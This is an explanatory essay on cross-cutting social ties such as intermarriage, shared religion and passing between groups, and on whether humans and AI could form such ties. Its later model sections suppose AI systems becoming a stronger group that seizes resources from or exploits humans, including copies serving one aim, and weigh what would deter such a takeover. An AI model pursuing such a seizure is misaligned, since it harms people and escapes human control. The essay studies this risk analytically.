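# Cross-cutting ties between groups, and whether humans and AI could form them

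## What are cross-cutting ties, and why ask about them for AI?

A cross-cutting tie is a relationship or shared identity that links members of two groups and divides loyalties within each. Examples include a marriage between feuding clans and a church whose members come from both sides of an ethnic divide. For more than a century, sociologists and political scientists have argued that societies with many such ties contain conflict better than societies in which every division separates the same groups. This argument matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because people will need some way to live alongside AI systems if those systems come to hold power of their own. The ties that helped human groups may have no counterpart between humans and AI.

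A settlement is an arrangement by which two groups divide power or resources and refrain from fighting. It can be a peace treaty or an unwritten understanding about which community fills which offices. Every settlement presupposes a group boundary, the line people use to decide who belongs to a group. A cleavage is a social division, such as religion, class or region, along which people may take sides. Most societies have several cleavages. They reinforce each other when people divided by one are also divided by the others, and they cross-cut when people on opposite sides of one are on the same side of another.

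Intermarriage, or marriage between members of different groups, is the most intimate of the ties. It leaves the boundary between the groups in place, at least at first, and links them because the spouses still come from different peoples. Assimilation goes further, changing one or both groups until the boundary no longer matters and there is nothing left for a tie to cross. Many intermarriages over several generations may end in assimilation, but a settlement can depend on intermarriage without the groups ever assimilating.

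### A society of 100 people

An example adapted from the political scientist Selway's *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures* (2011) shows the difference in numbers. In a group of 100 people, 50 are Blue by ethnicity and 50 are Green, while 50 follow the Alpha religion and 50 follow the Beta religion. Two very different societies could have these same totals.

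| | Religion coincides with ethnicity | Religion cuts across ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Alphas | 50 | 25 |
| Blue Betas | 0 | 25 |
| Green Alphas | 0 | 25 |
| Green Betas | 50 | 25 |
| People who share a religion with anyone in the other ethnic group | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Blue–Green pairs with a religion in common | 0 of 2,500 | 1,250 of 2,500 |

In the left-hand society, every Blue differs from every Green in religion as well as ethnicity. In the right-hand one, each Blue shares a religion with 25 Greens and differs in religion from 25 other Blues. Each ethnic group and each religion is the same size in both societies, so counting their members would not reveal this difference. The usual index of diversity rises with the number of distinct subgroups, so it gives the cross-cut society 0.75 and the divided one 0.5. Many researchers take a higher score to mean a greater danger of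 conflict, and Selway uses the example to show that the index may rank the two societies in the wrong order.

Selway's own measure treats cleavages as perfectly cross-cutting when they are statistically independent, so that knowing a person's ethnicity doesn't help predict their religion. For each cell of the table, the gap between the actual number of people and the number independence would predict (here, 25) is squared and divided by the predicted number. The sum of the results is χ², and the measure is 1 − √(χ²/nm), where n is the population and m is one less than the number of groups on whichever cleavage has fewer. The left-hand society scores 0 and the right-hand one scores 1.

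The head count in the table can be high even when a society is still almost completely split. Suppose one Blue in the left-hand society converts to Beta and one Green converts to Alpha. All 100 people now share a religion with someone in the other group, just as in the right-hand society. But only 98 of the 2,500 Blue–Green pairs share a religion, and Selway's measure rises only from 0 to 0.04. Two well-placed marriages can have a similar effect.

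Selway also imagines that all the Blues convert to Beta, so that the whole population has one religion. Every Blue–Green pair then shares a religion, twice as many pairs as in the cross-cut society. People on both sides can appeal to their common faith, but it no longer divides loyalties within either group. It gives no Blue a reason to side with some Greens against other Blues, and such divided loyalties are the part of the definition that theorists of cross-cutting cleavages have relied on most.

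### From Simmel to Lipset

The idea of cross-cutting ties goes back to the German sociologist Georg Simmel, who observed in *Soziologie* (1908) that people belong to many circles at once and so oppose some of the people they cooperate with for other purposes. *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*, an English adaptation, gives the example of merchants who unite to keep up prices but compete for every customer. Coser applied the idea to social stability in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), arguing that in flexible societies many conflicts crisscross, which prevents "basic cleavages along one axis". The American sociologist Lipset then applied it to government, concluding in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959) that stable democracy is more likely where people have "cross-cutting politically relevant affiliations" and weaker where divisions coincide.

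Lipset's clearest case of piling up is Austria before the Second World War. Social Catholics and Social Democrats there disagreed about the place of the church, the political rights of workers and the distribution of income, and they spent much of their social life in separate organisations. This is the pattern in the left-hand column of the table, with one or two more cleavages.

All three men wrote about groups that already lived in one society. Coser explicitly limited his claim to conflicts that leave a relationship's basic assumptions alone. These tend to steady the relationship, while conflicts between parties who no longer share the values on which the system's legitimacy rests threaten to break it. Lipset was explaining why elections survive, which is a narrower question than why peoples refrain from war. Applying the idea to two groups without a common state stretches it, and applying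 it to two kinds of mind stretches it further.

### The commitment problem

A settlement may need ties even when both sides gain from peace, partly because a party that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.

Suppose two groups share a province that yields 100 a year for two years. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the yield and give the rest to the winner. The older group would win nine times out of ten this year, but its rival is growing so fast that the older group would win only two times out of ten next year. If they split the yield 80 to 20 in both years, the older group would collect 160, against the 144 it can expect from fighting now, and its rival would collect 40, against 16. But in the second year the rival could expect 64 from a war, so it would have no reason to accept 20.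 The older group could then keep at most 36. Even if its rival gave up the whole yield in the first year, the older group would get only 136 in total, which is less than 144. So the older group attacks at once, although both groups can see that they would do better with the 80 to 20 split.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon stressed that the states in such arguments understand each other's motives perfectly and that those motives never change. They can still end up at war, without deception or unusual malice, because no one can enforce peace between them. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but who cannot trust each other not to shoot first unless there is an effective sheriff.

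Whether the groups can reach a peaceful deal depends heavily on how far and how fast power shifts. If the rising group's chance of victory reached only four in ten in the second year, it would settle for 32, the older group could keep up to 68, and a peaceful deal would be possible. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, likewise found that bargaining breaks down in several kinds of war when the distribution of power shifts far and fast. One kind is a dispute over something that itself confers power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. A concession in such a dispute keeps the peace for now but makes the next demand harder to refuse.

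In these models, the declining side attacks. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that the rising side has every reason to wait, but they add that history does not always fit this pattern. They count Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states that still went to war.

A tie between the groups doesn't change the balance of forces, so if it helps prevent war, it must do so by changing what the stronger side would lose by fighting. In the example, suppose that members of the rising group had relatives on the other side, and that harm to those relatives made a war in the second year worse by 10 for the rising group. The rising group would then settle for 54 instead of 64. The older group could keep as much as 46, and with a generous share in the first year it would no longer gain by attacking. That effect is modest relative to the stakes, which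 is one reason to take the idea seriously. We would need historical evidence to know whether real marriages and churches ever produced it.

### Why the problem arises for AI

Writers have already applied Fearon's argument to AI, but mostly to conflicts between states. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that rivals may attack a country that is close to building superintelligent AI because they could not believe any promise about how the AI would later be used. Superintelligent AI means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The structure looks much the same if humanity is the older group and AI systems are the rising one.

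Within a few years, AI systems have gone from completing sentences to writing working software and carrying out multi-step tasks with little supervision. If this growing ability turns into growing power, Powell's argument implies that a gradual shift would leave more room for a bargain than a sudden one.

Skill at such work does not yet give AI systems bargaining power, because companies own them and can withdraw them, and human courts and police still enforce agreements. The commitment problem between humans and AI becomes acute only if AI systems have aims that can diverge from people's and outgrow the institutions that could hold them to a bargain. No state has ever designed its rival's preferences, but developers do try to shape what an AI system wants. If they could do so reliably, people might be able to trust a promise from a stronger AI. Their methods are imperfect, so it remains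 an open question what else might hold a settlement together.

People who worry about this might argue that ties across the boundary softened settlements between human groups, and that humans and AI have no such ties. Conquerors and conquered could marry, worship together and in time become one people. The divisions between humans and AI seem to coincide as completely as those in the left-hand column of the table, because humans have parents, bodies and a limited lifespan, while AIs have none of these.

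The claim has two parts, which need different evidence. The first is that ties such as intermarriage and a common religion made settlements between human groups last longer or made them less harsh for the weaker side. Historians and social scientists can test this, although they have to consider that peace may have led to the marriages rather than the reverse. The second is that AI cannot have such ties. That depends on what AI systems are, what people come to feel about them, and what the law allows. It also depends on whether implants or copied minds could assimilate humans and AI into one population.

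The pessimistic conclusion requires both that cross-cutting ties keep the peace and that humans and AI cannot form them. If the first claim is false, AI's lack of relatives and co-religionists does no harm, because such ties were never what kept the peace. If only the second is false, the question becomes which ties to build and how soon. The second claim also requires that forming these ties be impossible, since a tie may be missing in 2026 only because nobody has yet had time or reason to form it.

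## How could ties across a group boundary keep the peace?

Ties between two groups could restrain them in four ways. They could divide a group over whether to fight, or give its members something to lose on the other side. They could also supply go-betweens who carry offers and information. Finally, the boundary could be so easy to cross that the losers of a fight would soon join the winners and share in what they had won. These mechanisms need different conditions, so a tie that supports one may not support the others.

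### Divided loyalties

The classic case is the Nuer, a cattle-herding people of the upper Nile in what is now South Sudan. In *The Nuer* (1940), the British anthropologist Evans-Pritchard described about 200,000 people with no government and no courts that could enforce a ruling. When one man killed another, the dead man's close relatives in the male line had to avenge him by killing the killer or one of the killer's male-line relatives, though they could accept compensation instead, in theory 40 to 50 cattle.

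In *The Peace in the Feud* (1955), the South African anthropologist Max Gluckman asked why the Nuer did not fall apart in endless revenge. His answer begins with the rule that a Nuer man could not marry a woman of his own clan, or any woman to whom he could trace kinship within six generations. The men who had to avenge one another therefore took wives from many other groups, and almost any neighbouring group came to include in-laws of at least one of them.

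A wife stayed attached to her own family and could make life unpleasant for a husband who quarrelled with them. Her brother had a duty to help her children, and Nuer believed his curse could ruin a nephew's cattle, crops and fishing. So each man had reasons, which his own brothers did not share, to stay on good terms with his wife's family. When the group had to choose between taking revenge and accepting cattle as compensation, some members would press for the cattle. The sociologist Joel Richmans, looking back on Gluckman's book *Custom and Conflict in Africa*, calls this principle "divide and cohere".

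Gluckman's clearest example comes from Elizabeth Colson's fieldwork among the Tonga of Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia. A man of the Antelope clan killed a man of the Lion clan. The British jailed the killer, but the Lions still broke off relations with the Antelopes who lived nearby. Women who had married into the other clan could no longer live with their husbands or cook for them. Then the child of an Antelope woman and a Lion man fell ill and died, and a diviner blamed the dead man's ghost, because nobody had paid compensation for the killing. The mother pressed her kinsmen to settle. The Antelopes offered compensation through in-laws who linked them to the Lions, and the clans made peace after the Antelopes promised cattle.

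Marriage worked here by making the quarrel painful for people on both sides who had no part in the killing. But the killer was already in a British prison, and the colonial government had shown that it would punish murder. The case is good evidence that in-laws can bring about a settlement, but weaker evidence that they could have prevented a revenge killing if there had been no police.

Divided loyalties can restrain a group only if the people with ties to the other side have a say in what their group does and can propose an alternative to revenge. The Nuer met both conditions. After a killing, Evans-Pritchard observed, the dead man's closest kin had to refuse compensation in cattle at first as a point of honour. More distant relatives, who would receive none of the cattle but had a right to speak, advised them to compromise. A group whose decisions rest with one person, or with a few people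 who all married within the group, would face much less pressure to compromise.

The Nuer evidence is also weaker than the theory Gluckman built on it. Nuer told Evans-Pritchard that "a feud never ends". Even after a settlement, the dead man's family used some of the compensation to marry a wife in his name and prayed that she would bear a son to avenge him.

Distance also mattered a great deal. People in the same village or neighbouring villages usually settled disputes quickly. Members of different large sections of a tribe often did not settle at all, and between tribes nobody offered or expected compensation. Evans-Pritchard heard that a feud was unlikely between groups that had often intermarried. But neighbours who intermarried also crossed each other's pastures, camped at the same water in the dry season and needed each other's help when food ran short. Marriage or any of these other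 ties could have kept the peace, and we cannot separate their effects using the Nuer material.

In the encyclopedia entry *Feud*, the anthropologist Leopold Pospisil attributed the difference between a feud and a war to political organisation and considered marriage rules irrelevant to it. Among the Kapauku of New Guinea, men of the same confederacy usually fought with sticks and killed nobody, while wars between confederacies involved slaughter, arson and rape. Pospisil also argued that feuds last longer where the authority over both sides is weaker. On this view, in-laws help settle quarrels between people who already live under some common authority, however slight.

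Gluckman conceded that feuds did break out, especially where the parties lived far apart and had few ties, and that the ties produced only a pressure towards peace. Ties also produced quarrels, because people fall out with those they deal with. Evans-Pritchard found that many Nuer disputes were about bride-wealth, the cattle a husband's family owed to his wife's. Gluckman proposed testing the theory among the Bedouin of Cyrenaica, in eastern Libya, whose law allowed men to marry within their own vengeance group. If marrying out is what divides loyalties, feuds there should be harder to contain.

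Later events in South Sudan count against a strong version of the theory. The Nuer and their Dinka neighbours have similar languages and customs, and Evans-Pritchard reported much mixing between them. Yet *Nuer Ethnicity Militarized* reports that after 1991 fighters on both sides abruptly abandoned long-standing restraints on violence against each other. *Peace is the Name of Our Cattle Camp* (Ryle and Amuom, 2018) reports an upsurge of cattle raids and revenge killings in many herding areas after the peace agreement of 2005 and independence in 2011.

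War can also destroy the ties that are supposed to prevent it. In a summary published by the Conflict Sensitivity Resource Facility, Naomi Pendle describes how decades of armed conflict broke up the shared lands that western Dinka and Nuer had used for marriage, trade and burial. *Violence, Legitimacy, and Prophecy* (Hutchinson and Pendle, 2015) describes a Nuer prophet who rejected aggression and encouraged both peace and marriage with Dinka neighbours. If leaders who want peace also promote marriages, judging by the number of marriages will overstate how much peace the marriages caused.

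Compensation has nonetheless survived inside Nuer communities. Ngeprial's *Dispute Management through Cattle Compensation Among the Nuer in Greater Akobo* finds that it is still the most credible way to settle disputes among the Lou Nuer, one of the tribes Evans-Pritchard studied. That fits the older pattern. Divided loyalties seem to keep the peace best among people who already form a community, and settling disputes between two separate peoples is harder.

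### Relatives as a stake or as hostages

Relatives across the boundary can deter even a completely united group from fighting. Its members may all want to fight but hold back because fighting would harm a sister or a grandchild. The same kind of stake made a bargain possible in the example of the shared province.

This works only if the people who decide on war care about the relatives at risk and can't easily bring them home first. Tonga men who lived in the other clan's villages told Colson that in earlier times they would have fled home after such a killing. Their families would then have had nobody there to lose. Gluckman supposed that when a Nuer man lived among the avengers, the danger to him pushed his relatives to settle, but admitted that Evans-Pritchard did not say so. The man would also have wanted a settlement, since his house and interests were there.

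Having relatives in the other group also affects the terms of peace. If only one side has relatives at risk, it bargains from a weaker position, so a cautious group has a reason to keep its children at home. Exchanges in both directions avoid this problem, and rulers sometimes arranged such exchanges when they married their children into rival houses.

A threat to harm a hostage fails if the hostage is the wrong person. Evans-Pritchard was at a Nuer cattle camp when the colonial government seized hostages to force the people there to hand over two prophets. The Nuer complained mainly that the hostages did not belong to the prophets' lineages and so had nothing to do with the matter. Officials had chosen the hostages by place, but under Nuer rules they had to come from the prophets' lineages.

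Whoever holds a hostage must also be willing to carry out the threat, but doing so ends their leverage and creates a new reason for revenge. An AI system would also make a poor hostage because its side might lose very little if the holder destroyed it while a copy was running safely elsewhere.

### Go-betweens

Groups sometimes fight because each overrates its own chances of winning. Suppose two groups dispute land worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war, whoever won. The first group believes it would win seven times out of ten, so it expects 60 from fighting. The second believes it would win six times out of ten, so it expects 50. Satisfying both would take 110, but the land is worth only 100. If someone both sides trust could convince them that the first group would win only six times out of ten, their expectations would fall to 50 and 30, and many ways of dividing the land would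 be better for both than war.

People with family on both sides are well suited to this work because they can travel between the groups, know both well, and would suffer if a lie led to war. The in-laws who carried the Antelopes' offer to the Lions are an example. But a go-between doesn't have to be a relative. Among the Nuer, the leopard-skin chief served as go-between. He was a ritual figure with a sacred connection to the earth and no power to give orders.

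After a killing, the chief carried messages between the two sides and gave both a way to back down without shame. The killer took refuge in the chief's home. The chief visited the dead man's family, urged them to accept cattle and threatened to curse them if they held out too long. When they gave way, they could say they did so to honour him. He also delivered the cattle, because the killer's family did not dare to go with him. He often made no profit, since he had fed the killer for weeks and might contribute a cow himself.

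Evans-Pritchard listed the conditions a chief needed to settle a lesser dispute, such as one over a stolen cow. Both parties had to want a settlement and respect the chief's sacred position and customary role. Everyone had to talk until they largely agreed. The loser had to be able to yield to the chief and elders without losing face, and had to recognise some justice in the other side's case. He never saw this procedure used and thought people rarely resorted to it, and then only if they were fairly close neighbours with many ties to each other.

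Better information also doesn't solve the commitment problem, which the two groups in the province faced even though they had nothing left to learn about each other. A go-between can at most add a penalty for breaking a promise, as the chief's curse did for people who believed in it.

### Porous membership

A group that wins control of a country's mines and government jobs has to keep the losers out of them. If the losers can learn the winners' language, change their names and apply for the same jobs, each original winner ends up with less, and the victory may not have been worth fighting for. In the economic model that Caselli and Coleman (2013) present in *On the Theory of Ethnic Conflict*, a strong group may leave a weak one alone purely out of self-interest, because it expects that too many of the weak group's members would join it after a victory.

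Passing means being accepted as a member of a group one was not born into. The model has two groups in a population of size 1. The stronger group, A, makes up a share n of the population. Each member of A has an income yA that nobody can seize, such as earnings from skills, and each member of the weaker group, B, has an income yB. There is also a common resource worth z, such as land or oil. In peacetime everyone gets an equal share of it, so a member of A receives yA + z.

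Group A decides first whether to seize the resource. Seizing it destroys a fraction δ of everyone's income, through the cost of repression and the waste of keeping talented members of B out of important jobs. Members of B then decide whether to pass as members of A, which costs them φ times their income. This might include lost business contacts, a move to a place where nobody knows their ancestry, forged documents, and the pain of giving up an identity. Those who pass share the resource equally with the original members. If A's final size is n′, each original member receives (1 − δ)(yA + z/n′).

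Someone who passes gains z/n′ and gives up φyB. Each new arrival makes the shares smaller, so people stop passing when the share has shrunk to the cost. That happens when A reaches the size

n̄ = z/(φyB).

If A is already at least this large, nobody passes. If n̄ is 1 or more, everybody does.

Group A can work this out in advance and compare seizure with peace. Setting (1 − δ)(yA + z/n′) equal to yA + z and solving for n′ gives the size at which A would gain nothing by seizing the resource:

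ñ = (1 − δ)z/(δyA + z).

A gains from seizure if it expects to end up smaller than ñ. In a larger group, too many people would share the spoils for each share to make up for the damage. A's final size will be n if nobody passes and n̄ if some people do, so it exploits B only if both are below ñ, or max(n, n̄) < ñ. When everyone would pass, n̄ is at least 1, and because ñ is always less than 1, A keeps the peace.

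### The model in numbers

Suppose A is 40 per cent of the population, both groups have incomes of 1, the common resource is worth 0.5, and seizing it destroys a tenth of all income. Then ñ is 0.45/0.6, or 0.75. In peacetime a member of A receives 1.5. The table shows what would happen if A seized the resource, at four different costs of passing.

| Passing cost φ | n̄ | Share of the population that would pass | A's final size | Income of an original member of A | A's choice |
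|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 1 | 1.35 | Peace |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 22.5% | 0.625 | 1.62 | Exploitation |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0% | 0.4 | 2.025 | Exploitation |
| Infinite | 0 | 0% | 0.4 | 2.025 | Exploitation |

A's decision changes at a passing cost of about 0.67, where n̄ equals 0.75. Below that cost, A expects so many newcomers that it leaves the resource alone. Between 0.67 and 1.25, some members of B would pass, but too few to deter A. At 1.25 or above, nobody passes.

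When passing has a cost of 0.8, those who pass receive 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.9, the same as those who stay in B, because people keep passing until it no longer brings any advantage. In peacetime they would have received 1.5. An open boundary therefore protects the weaker group mainly by discouraging the attack. In this model, once A has decided to attack, nobody in B can avoid the loss by passing through a partly open boundary.

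A more valuable resource can make peace more likely. With φ at 0.8 and the other numbers unchanged, A exploits B only when the resource is worth between 0.08 and 0.62. Below that range, the resource would not make up for the damage, and above it, the resource would attract so many newcomers that A would be better off sharing it from the start. The upper limit rises as passing gets harder, to 1.7 when φ is 2, and disappears when passing is impossible.

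### Do real boundaries behave this way?

Caselli and Coleman offer good evidence that people can pass as members of another ethnic group. In an experiment in Uganda by Habyarimana and colleagues, participants looked at digital images of strangers and guessed their ethnic group. Members of the largest group, the Baganda, recognised one another about 70 per cent of the time and mistook about 20 per cent of outsiders for Baganda. With the right incentives, some people fooled members of another group about their ethnicity.

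Evidence that hard boundaries cause conflict is less direct. Caselli and Coleman cite work by Desmet and colleagues, who found that divisions between languages predict conflict only if the languages separated long ago. Languages that separated earlier are usually harder for each other's speakers to learn, which means a higher φ. But speakers of very different languages may also want different things from the state, which could cause conflict without any fear of infiltration. Caselli and Coleman acknowledge that nobody has yet systematically measured the distance between ethnic groups.

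They also retell a case in which the stronger group changed the boundary. In seventeenth-century North America, the English at first called themselves Christians and enslaved Africans heathens. Some of the enslaved then became Christians, which threatened to make baptism a way out of slavery. After about 1680, the colonists spoke of whites and blacks instead. The model holds φ fixed, but these colonists replaced a boundary that people could cross with one based on race, which they could not. A weaker group that relies on an open boundary therefore runs the risk that the stronger group will close it.

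### When nobody can pass

If AI systems became the stronger group, φ, the difficulty of joining that group, would be infinite for biological humans. No one today can become an AI system by learning a language or changing a name. In this model, merging with AI through implants or uploaded minds would matter chiefly because it would lower φ.

As φ grows without limit, n̄ falls to zero and the condition for exploitation becomes n < ñ, so fear of infiltration no longer deters a group. In the example, A has 40 per cent of the population, well under the limit of 75 per cent, so it takes the resource. A more valuable resource now only makes taking it more attractive.

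The stronger group may still hold back if its members would lose more from exploitation than they would gain. With the other numbers unchanged, A would keep the peace if seizing the resource destroyed more than a third of all income. It would also keep the peace if its own members had incomes above 6.25 each, because losing a tenth of that income would outweigh their gain from the resource.

Caselli and Coleman interpret the end of apartheid in South Africa this way. Black South Africans could not pass as white, and a small white minority had rich mines to divide. But as the economy moved away from mining, mineral sales fell from 25 per cent of national income in 1980 to 11 per cent in 1994, while sanctions made the regime more expensive. White leaders then began to give up power, although the boundary was as hard to cross as before. Other explanations, including the resistance of black South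 Africans, also fit these events, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the model than as a test of it.

Neither deterrent seems likely to protect people from a much more capable AI. Part of δ is the loss from excluding talented members of the weaker group, and that loss shrinks if AI systems can do the same work better. Cheap automated surveillance could also reduce the cost of repression. δ would be higher if people resisted, or if AI systems still depended on them to run power stations and chip factories.

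Wealth deters A only because the model makes the damage proportional to income. If seizing the resource reduced the income of each member of A by a fixed amount L, they would compare yA + z in peace with yA + z/n − L after the seizure. The income yA cancels out, so a rich A would be no more cautious than a poor one. A conflict that wrecked the whole economy would resemble the proportional case, and a quick takeover that left AI's own assets intact would be more like the fixed one.

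### Copies and equal shares

Caselli and Coleman wrote about human populations, whose size changes slowly, and assumed that group members divide the spoils equally. They report that their results still hold if leaders take a larger share. AI systems raise a more basic problem, because it isn't clear what would count as a member. Developers can run many copies of one system, and the number of copies can change within hours.

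Suppose first that every AI copy wants its own share. If 40 AI systems and 60 people divide a resource of 50 units equally, the people receive 30 in total. If the AI systems then multiply to 540, they make up nine tenths of the population. The model now predicts peace, because such a large majority gains little by excluding the rest. But an equal division among 600 leaves the people with 5 units in total. They have lost most of their share even though no one seized it, which is a reason for a settlement with AI to fix shares by group rather than by head.

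If the copies instead all serve a single aim and want nothing for themselves, the spoils go to what is effectively one very small group, however many copies are running. If A counted as 1 per cent of the population in the earlier example, each unit of A would receive 45.9 from seizing the resource, compared with 1.5 in peace. A would hold back only if seizure destroyed about 97 per cent of all income. This case is much more dangerous than the previous one, and we cannot tell from the model which case real AI systems would resemble.

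The model also assumes that A's members have identical interests and choose together. AI systems from rival companies, trained for different purposes, might have no common interest against humanity. But Caselli and Coleman's argument that groups tend to form along lines that are easy to police suggests one reason to worry about an AI coalition, since few lines would be easier to police than the one between a program and a human body.

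### If the weaker group can fight or bargain

Caselli and Coleman also consider what happens if B can resist. Suppose that nobody can pass as a member of the other group, and that open war destroys a quarter of all income and leaves A with 70 per cent of the resource. A member of B receives 0.9 by submitting and about 0.94 by fighting, so B fights. A member of A then receives about 1.41, less than the 1.5 that everyone would have had in peace.

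In this version, B's ability to resist does not by itself produce peace, because B can also seize the resource if A does not. With these numbers, B would gain by doing so. Each of its members would receive 1.65, each of A's would be left with 0.9, and A would have no later chance to respond. Fearing this, A attacks first, and both groups end up poorer than in peace. If war destroyed 30 per cent of income instead, B would do better to submit, and A would exploit it without a fight. Whether a much stronger AI would have reason to fear a similar move by people depends on how much control they kept over its hardware and power supply.

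Both groups could do better with a bargain. If A exploits a group B that can neither pass as members of A nor resist, each member of A receives 2.025 and each member of B receives 0.9. Without the destruction, they could receive 2.1 and 1.1. Caselli and Coleman leave such deals out because they depend on binding promises. A would control the whole resource and would have to hand over B's share year after year, while B would have to refrain from taking advantage whenever A relaxed. When people cannot pass, the two groups still face the commitment problem that cross-cutting ties were supposed to ease.

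## Did intermarriage keep the peace between human groups?

Until the First World War most European states had monarchs, and marriages between ruling families were part of foreign policy. Rulers arranged or approved their close relatives' marriages, often with the stated aim of ending a war or preventing another. These families are a good first test of whether marriage keeps the peace, because the people with relatives on the other side also decided whether to fight. A king with a daughter at a rival court could keep his army at home, whereas a Nuer man with in-laws among his enemies could only argue for compromise.

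### Royal marriages and royal deaths

*A Network of Thrones* (Benzell and Cooke, 2021) links royal family trees to war records for Europe's Christian monarchies from 1495 to 1918. An earlier draft (Benzell and Cooke, 2018) describes the method in detail and covers 865 pairs of countries, which were at war with each other in 4 per cent of the years observed. Some pairs never fought, while Austria and France were at war in a quarter of the 363 years in which both had monarchs.

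Benzell and Cooke found no consistent relationship between how closely rulers were related and how often they fought. But this comparison is biased against finding that marriage kept the peace, because families tended to arrange matches where they feared a war.

Suppose one pair of rulers has a dangerous dispute in 10 years out of 100, and another pair in only 2. The first pair marry their children to each other because they know the danger, and the second pair don't. Suppose also that related rulers settle 80 per cent of their disputes peacefully, and unrelated rulers 50 per cent. The first pair then go to war in 2 years out of 100, rather than the 5 they would have had without the marriage. The second pair go to war in 1, so anyone comparing the two pairs would wrongly conclude that marriage doubles the risk of war.

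Benzell and Cooke got round this problem with an idea from the Dutch humanist Erasmus, according to *Family ties* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the research. In *Education of a Christian Prince* (1516), Erasmus granted that a marriage might secure peace, but not for ever, because when either spouse dies "the bond of accord is broken". Families arranged marriages with war in mind, but they did not control when a princess would die in childbirth. If family ties restrain rulers, war should become more likely after such a death.

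Benzell and Cooke therefore treated Europe's living royals as a network, with links between each person and their parents, children, siblings and spouse. They counted the links in the shortest chain between each pair of rulers. If a king has married another king's daughter, the two kings are two links apart, husband to wife and wife to father. When the wife dies, the shortest remaining chain may be five links long, through a niece, or there may be no chain at all.

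Benzell and Cooke found 274 people whose deaths broke a shortest chain between two rulers. On average, each person linked 16 pairs of rulers. The researchers dropped 12 people whose deaths might have had political causes, including seven who were assassinated and a duke hit by a cannonball. Most of the others whose cause of death they could trace had died of illness, old age or childbirth.

War became more common after these deaths and stayed so for about eight years, roughly the time the families took to rebuild their connections. New wars started more often, and existing wars lasted longer. Deaths of rulers' close relatives in general brought no such increase, so grief or upheaval at court is unlikely to explain the result.

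The best-known figure concerns two rulers whose only tie is that their children are married to each other. If they lose that tie, the chance of war between them in a given year rises by 9.5 percentage points. To reach this figure, Benzell and Cooke scored closeness as 1/d, where d is the number of links between two rulers. These rulers are three links apart, so they score 1/3, while rulers with no tie score 0. In the draft, moving from 0 to 1 on this scale lowers the yearly chance of war by an estimated 27.5 percentage points. A third of that is 9.2, slightly below the published figure.

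Few deaths changed a relationship so drastically. A typical one lowered the score by 0.06, about the difference between four links and five, and raised the yearly chance of war by 1.65 percentage points, plus or minus 0.8. The figure of 9.5 is therefore a linear extrapolation well beyond most of the evidence. Even so, 1.65 points is a large increase from the death of one aunt or cousin, given that the average risk was 4 per cent.

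Some of the checks in the draft leave room for doubt. War was already somewhat more common just before the deaths that broke a chain. Benzell and Cooke suggest that a dying relative may have stopped carrying messages a year or two early, or that historians later dated some wars from minor skirmishes that would otherwise have come to nothing. Both explanations are plausible, but there is no direct evidence for either. When they left out the deaths of rulers, the estimated effect fell by almost half, so disputes over succession may account for part of it. When they used only the deaths of people with no close connection to either country, the estimate grew by more than half. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but it seems fairly safe to say there is one, since none of 10,000 simulations with randomly placed deaths produced a result as strong as the real one.

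The method also measures only what happens when rulers lose a tie, not whether a new marriage would have calmed two unconnected rulers. Benzell and Cooke tried to test this by looking at pairs of rulers where one's firstborn happened to be a boy and the other's a girl, so the children could have married. Too few of these marriages took place to give a clear result.

That gap matters for their most ambitious claim, that growing kinship between rulers explains nearly half of the decline in European war after 1800. In the draft, countries were at war in 2.99 per cent of pair-years between 1495 and 1600 and in 1.36 per cent between 1800 and 1918, a fall of 1.63 percentage points. If nineteenth-century rulers had been only as closely related as sixteenth-century rulers, their average closeness would have been 0.073 instead of 0.118. Using the effect they estimate for the years after 1800, Benzell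 and Cooke calculate that this would have raised the frequency of war by 0.78 percentage points, or 48 per cent of the fall.

They call this a rough approximation, and it deserves less confidence than the finding about deaths. It assumes that gaining a relative helps as much as losing one hurts. It also attributes the largest effect to kinship in the century when kings were losing control of policy. In 1816, rulers had unlimited authority in 11 of the 16 monarchies covered by a standard index, and by 1900 only two did. Over the whole period, decades with more kinship tended to have less war, but the correlation is weak (−0.2).

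Royal relatives could serve as hostages, envoys or spies. Catherine, a daughter of the Habsburg ruler Ferdinand I, married the king of Poland and regularly wrote home about her husband's dealings with Muscovy. The deaths of such women would have removed both a stake in peace and a source of information, so the European data cannot show which loss mattered more.

### Heirs and cousins

Erasmus's second and, in his view, more serious objection to royal marriages was that they led to wars, because the children inherited claims to thrones. Such claims were a regular part of the system. *The Dynastic Marriage*, a history of the practice, notes that marriage contracts were often part of peace treaties and often brought claims to another family's lands. The Habsburgs built much of their empire this way. Maximilian I gained territory in the Low Countries by marrying Mary of Burgundy in 1477, and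 an unofficial family motto was that Austria should marry while others waged war.

Benzell and Cooke also found some support for Erasmus. After controlling for living ties, they found that rulers who shared a great-grandparent or closer ancestor were about 3 percentage points more likely to be at war with each other in a given year. They consider this evidence only suggestive, because they had no equivalent of the sudden deaths to test it with. If it is right, a marriage could discourage war between the couple's fathers but later give the couple's grandsons something to fight over. But the share of rulers with such a common ancestor stayed roughly constant over the centuries, so this effect probably did not cancel out the growth in living ties.

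Gardner (2018) reaches a compatible conclusion from a separate analysis of European monarchs in *An Unforgetting Wrath*, a dissertation on dynasties and political violence. Gardner argues that their wars depended mainly on social expectations about which relatives deserved loyalty and which were rivals for an inheritance. On this account, a brother-in-law with no claim to the throne was a natural ally, while a cousin with a good claim was a threat.

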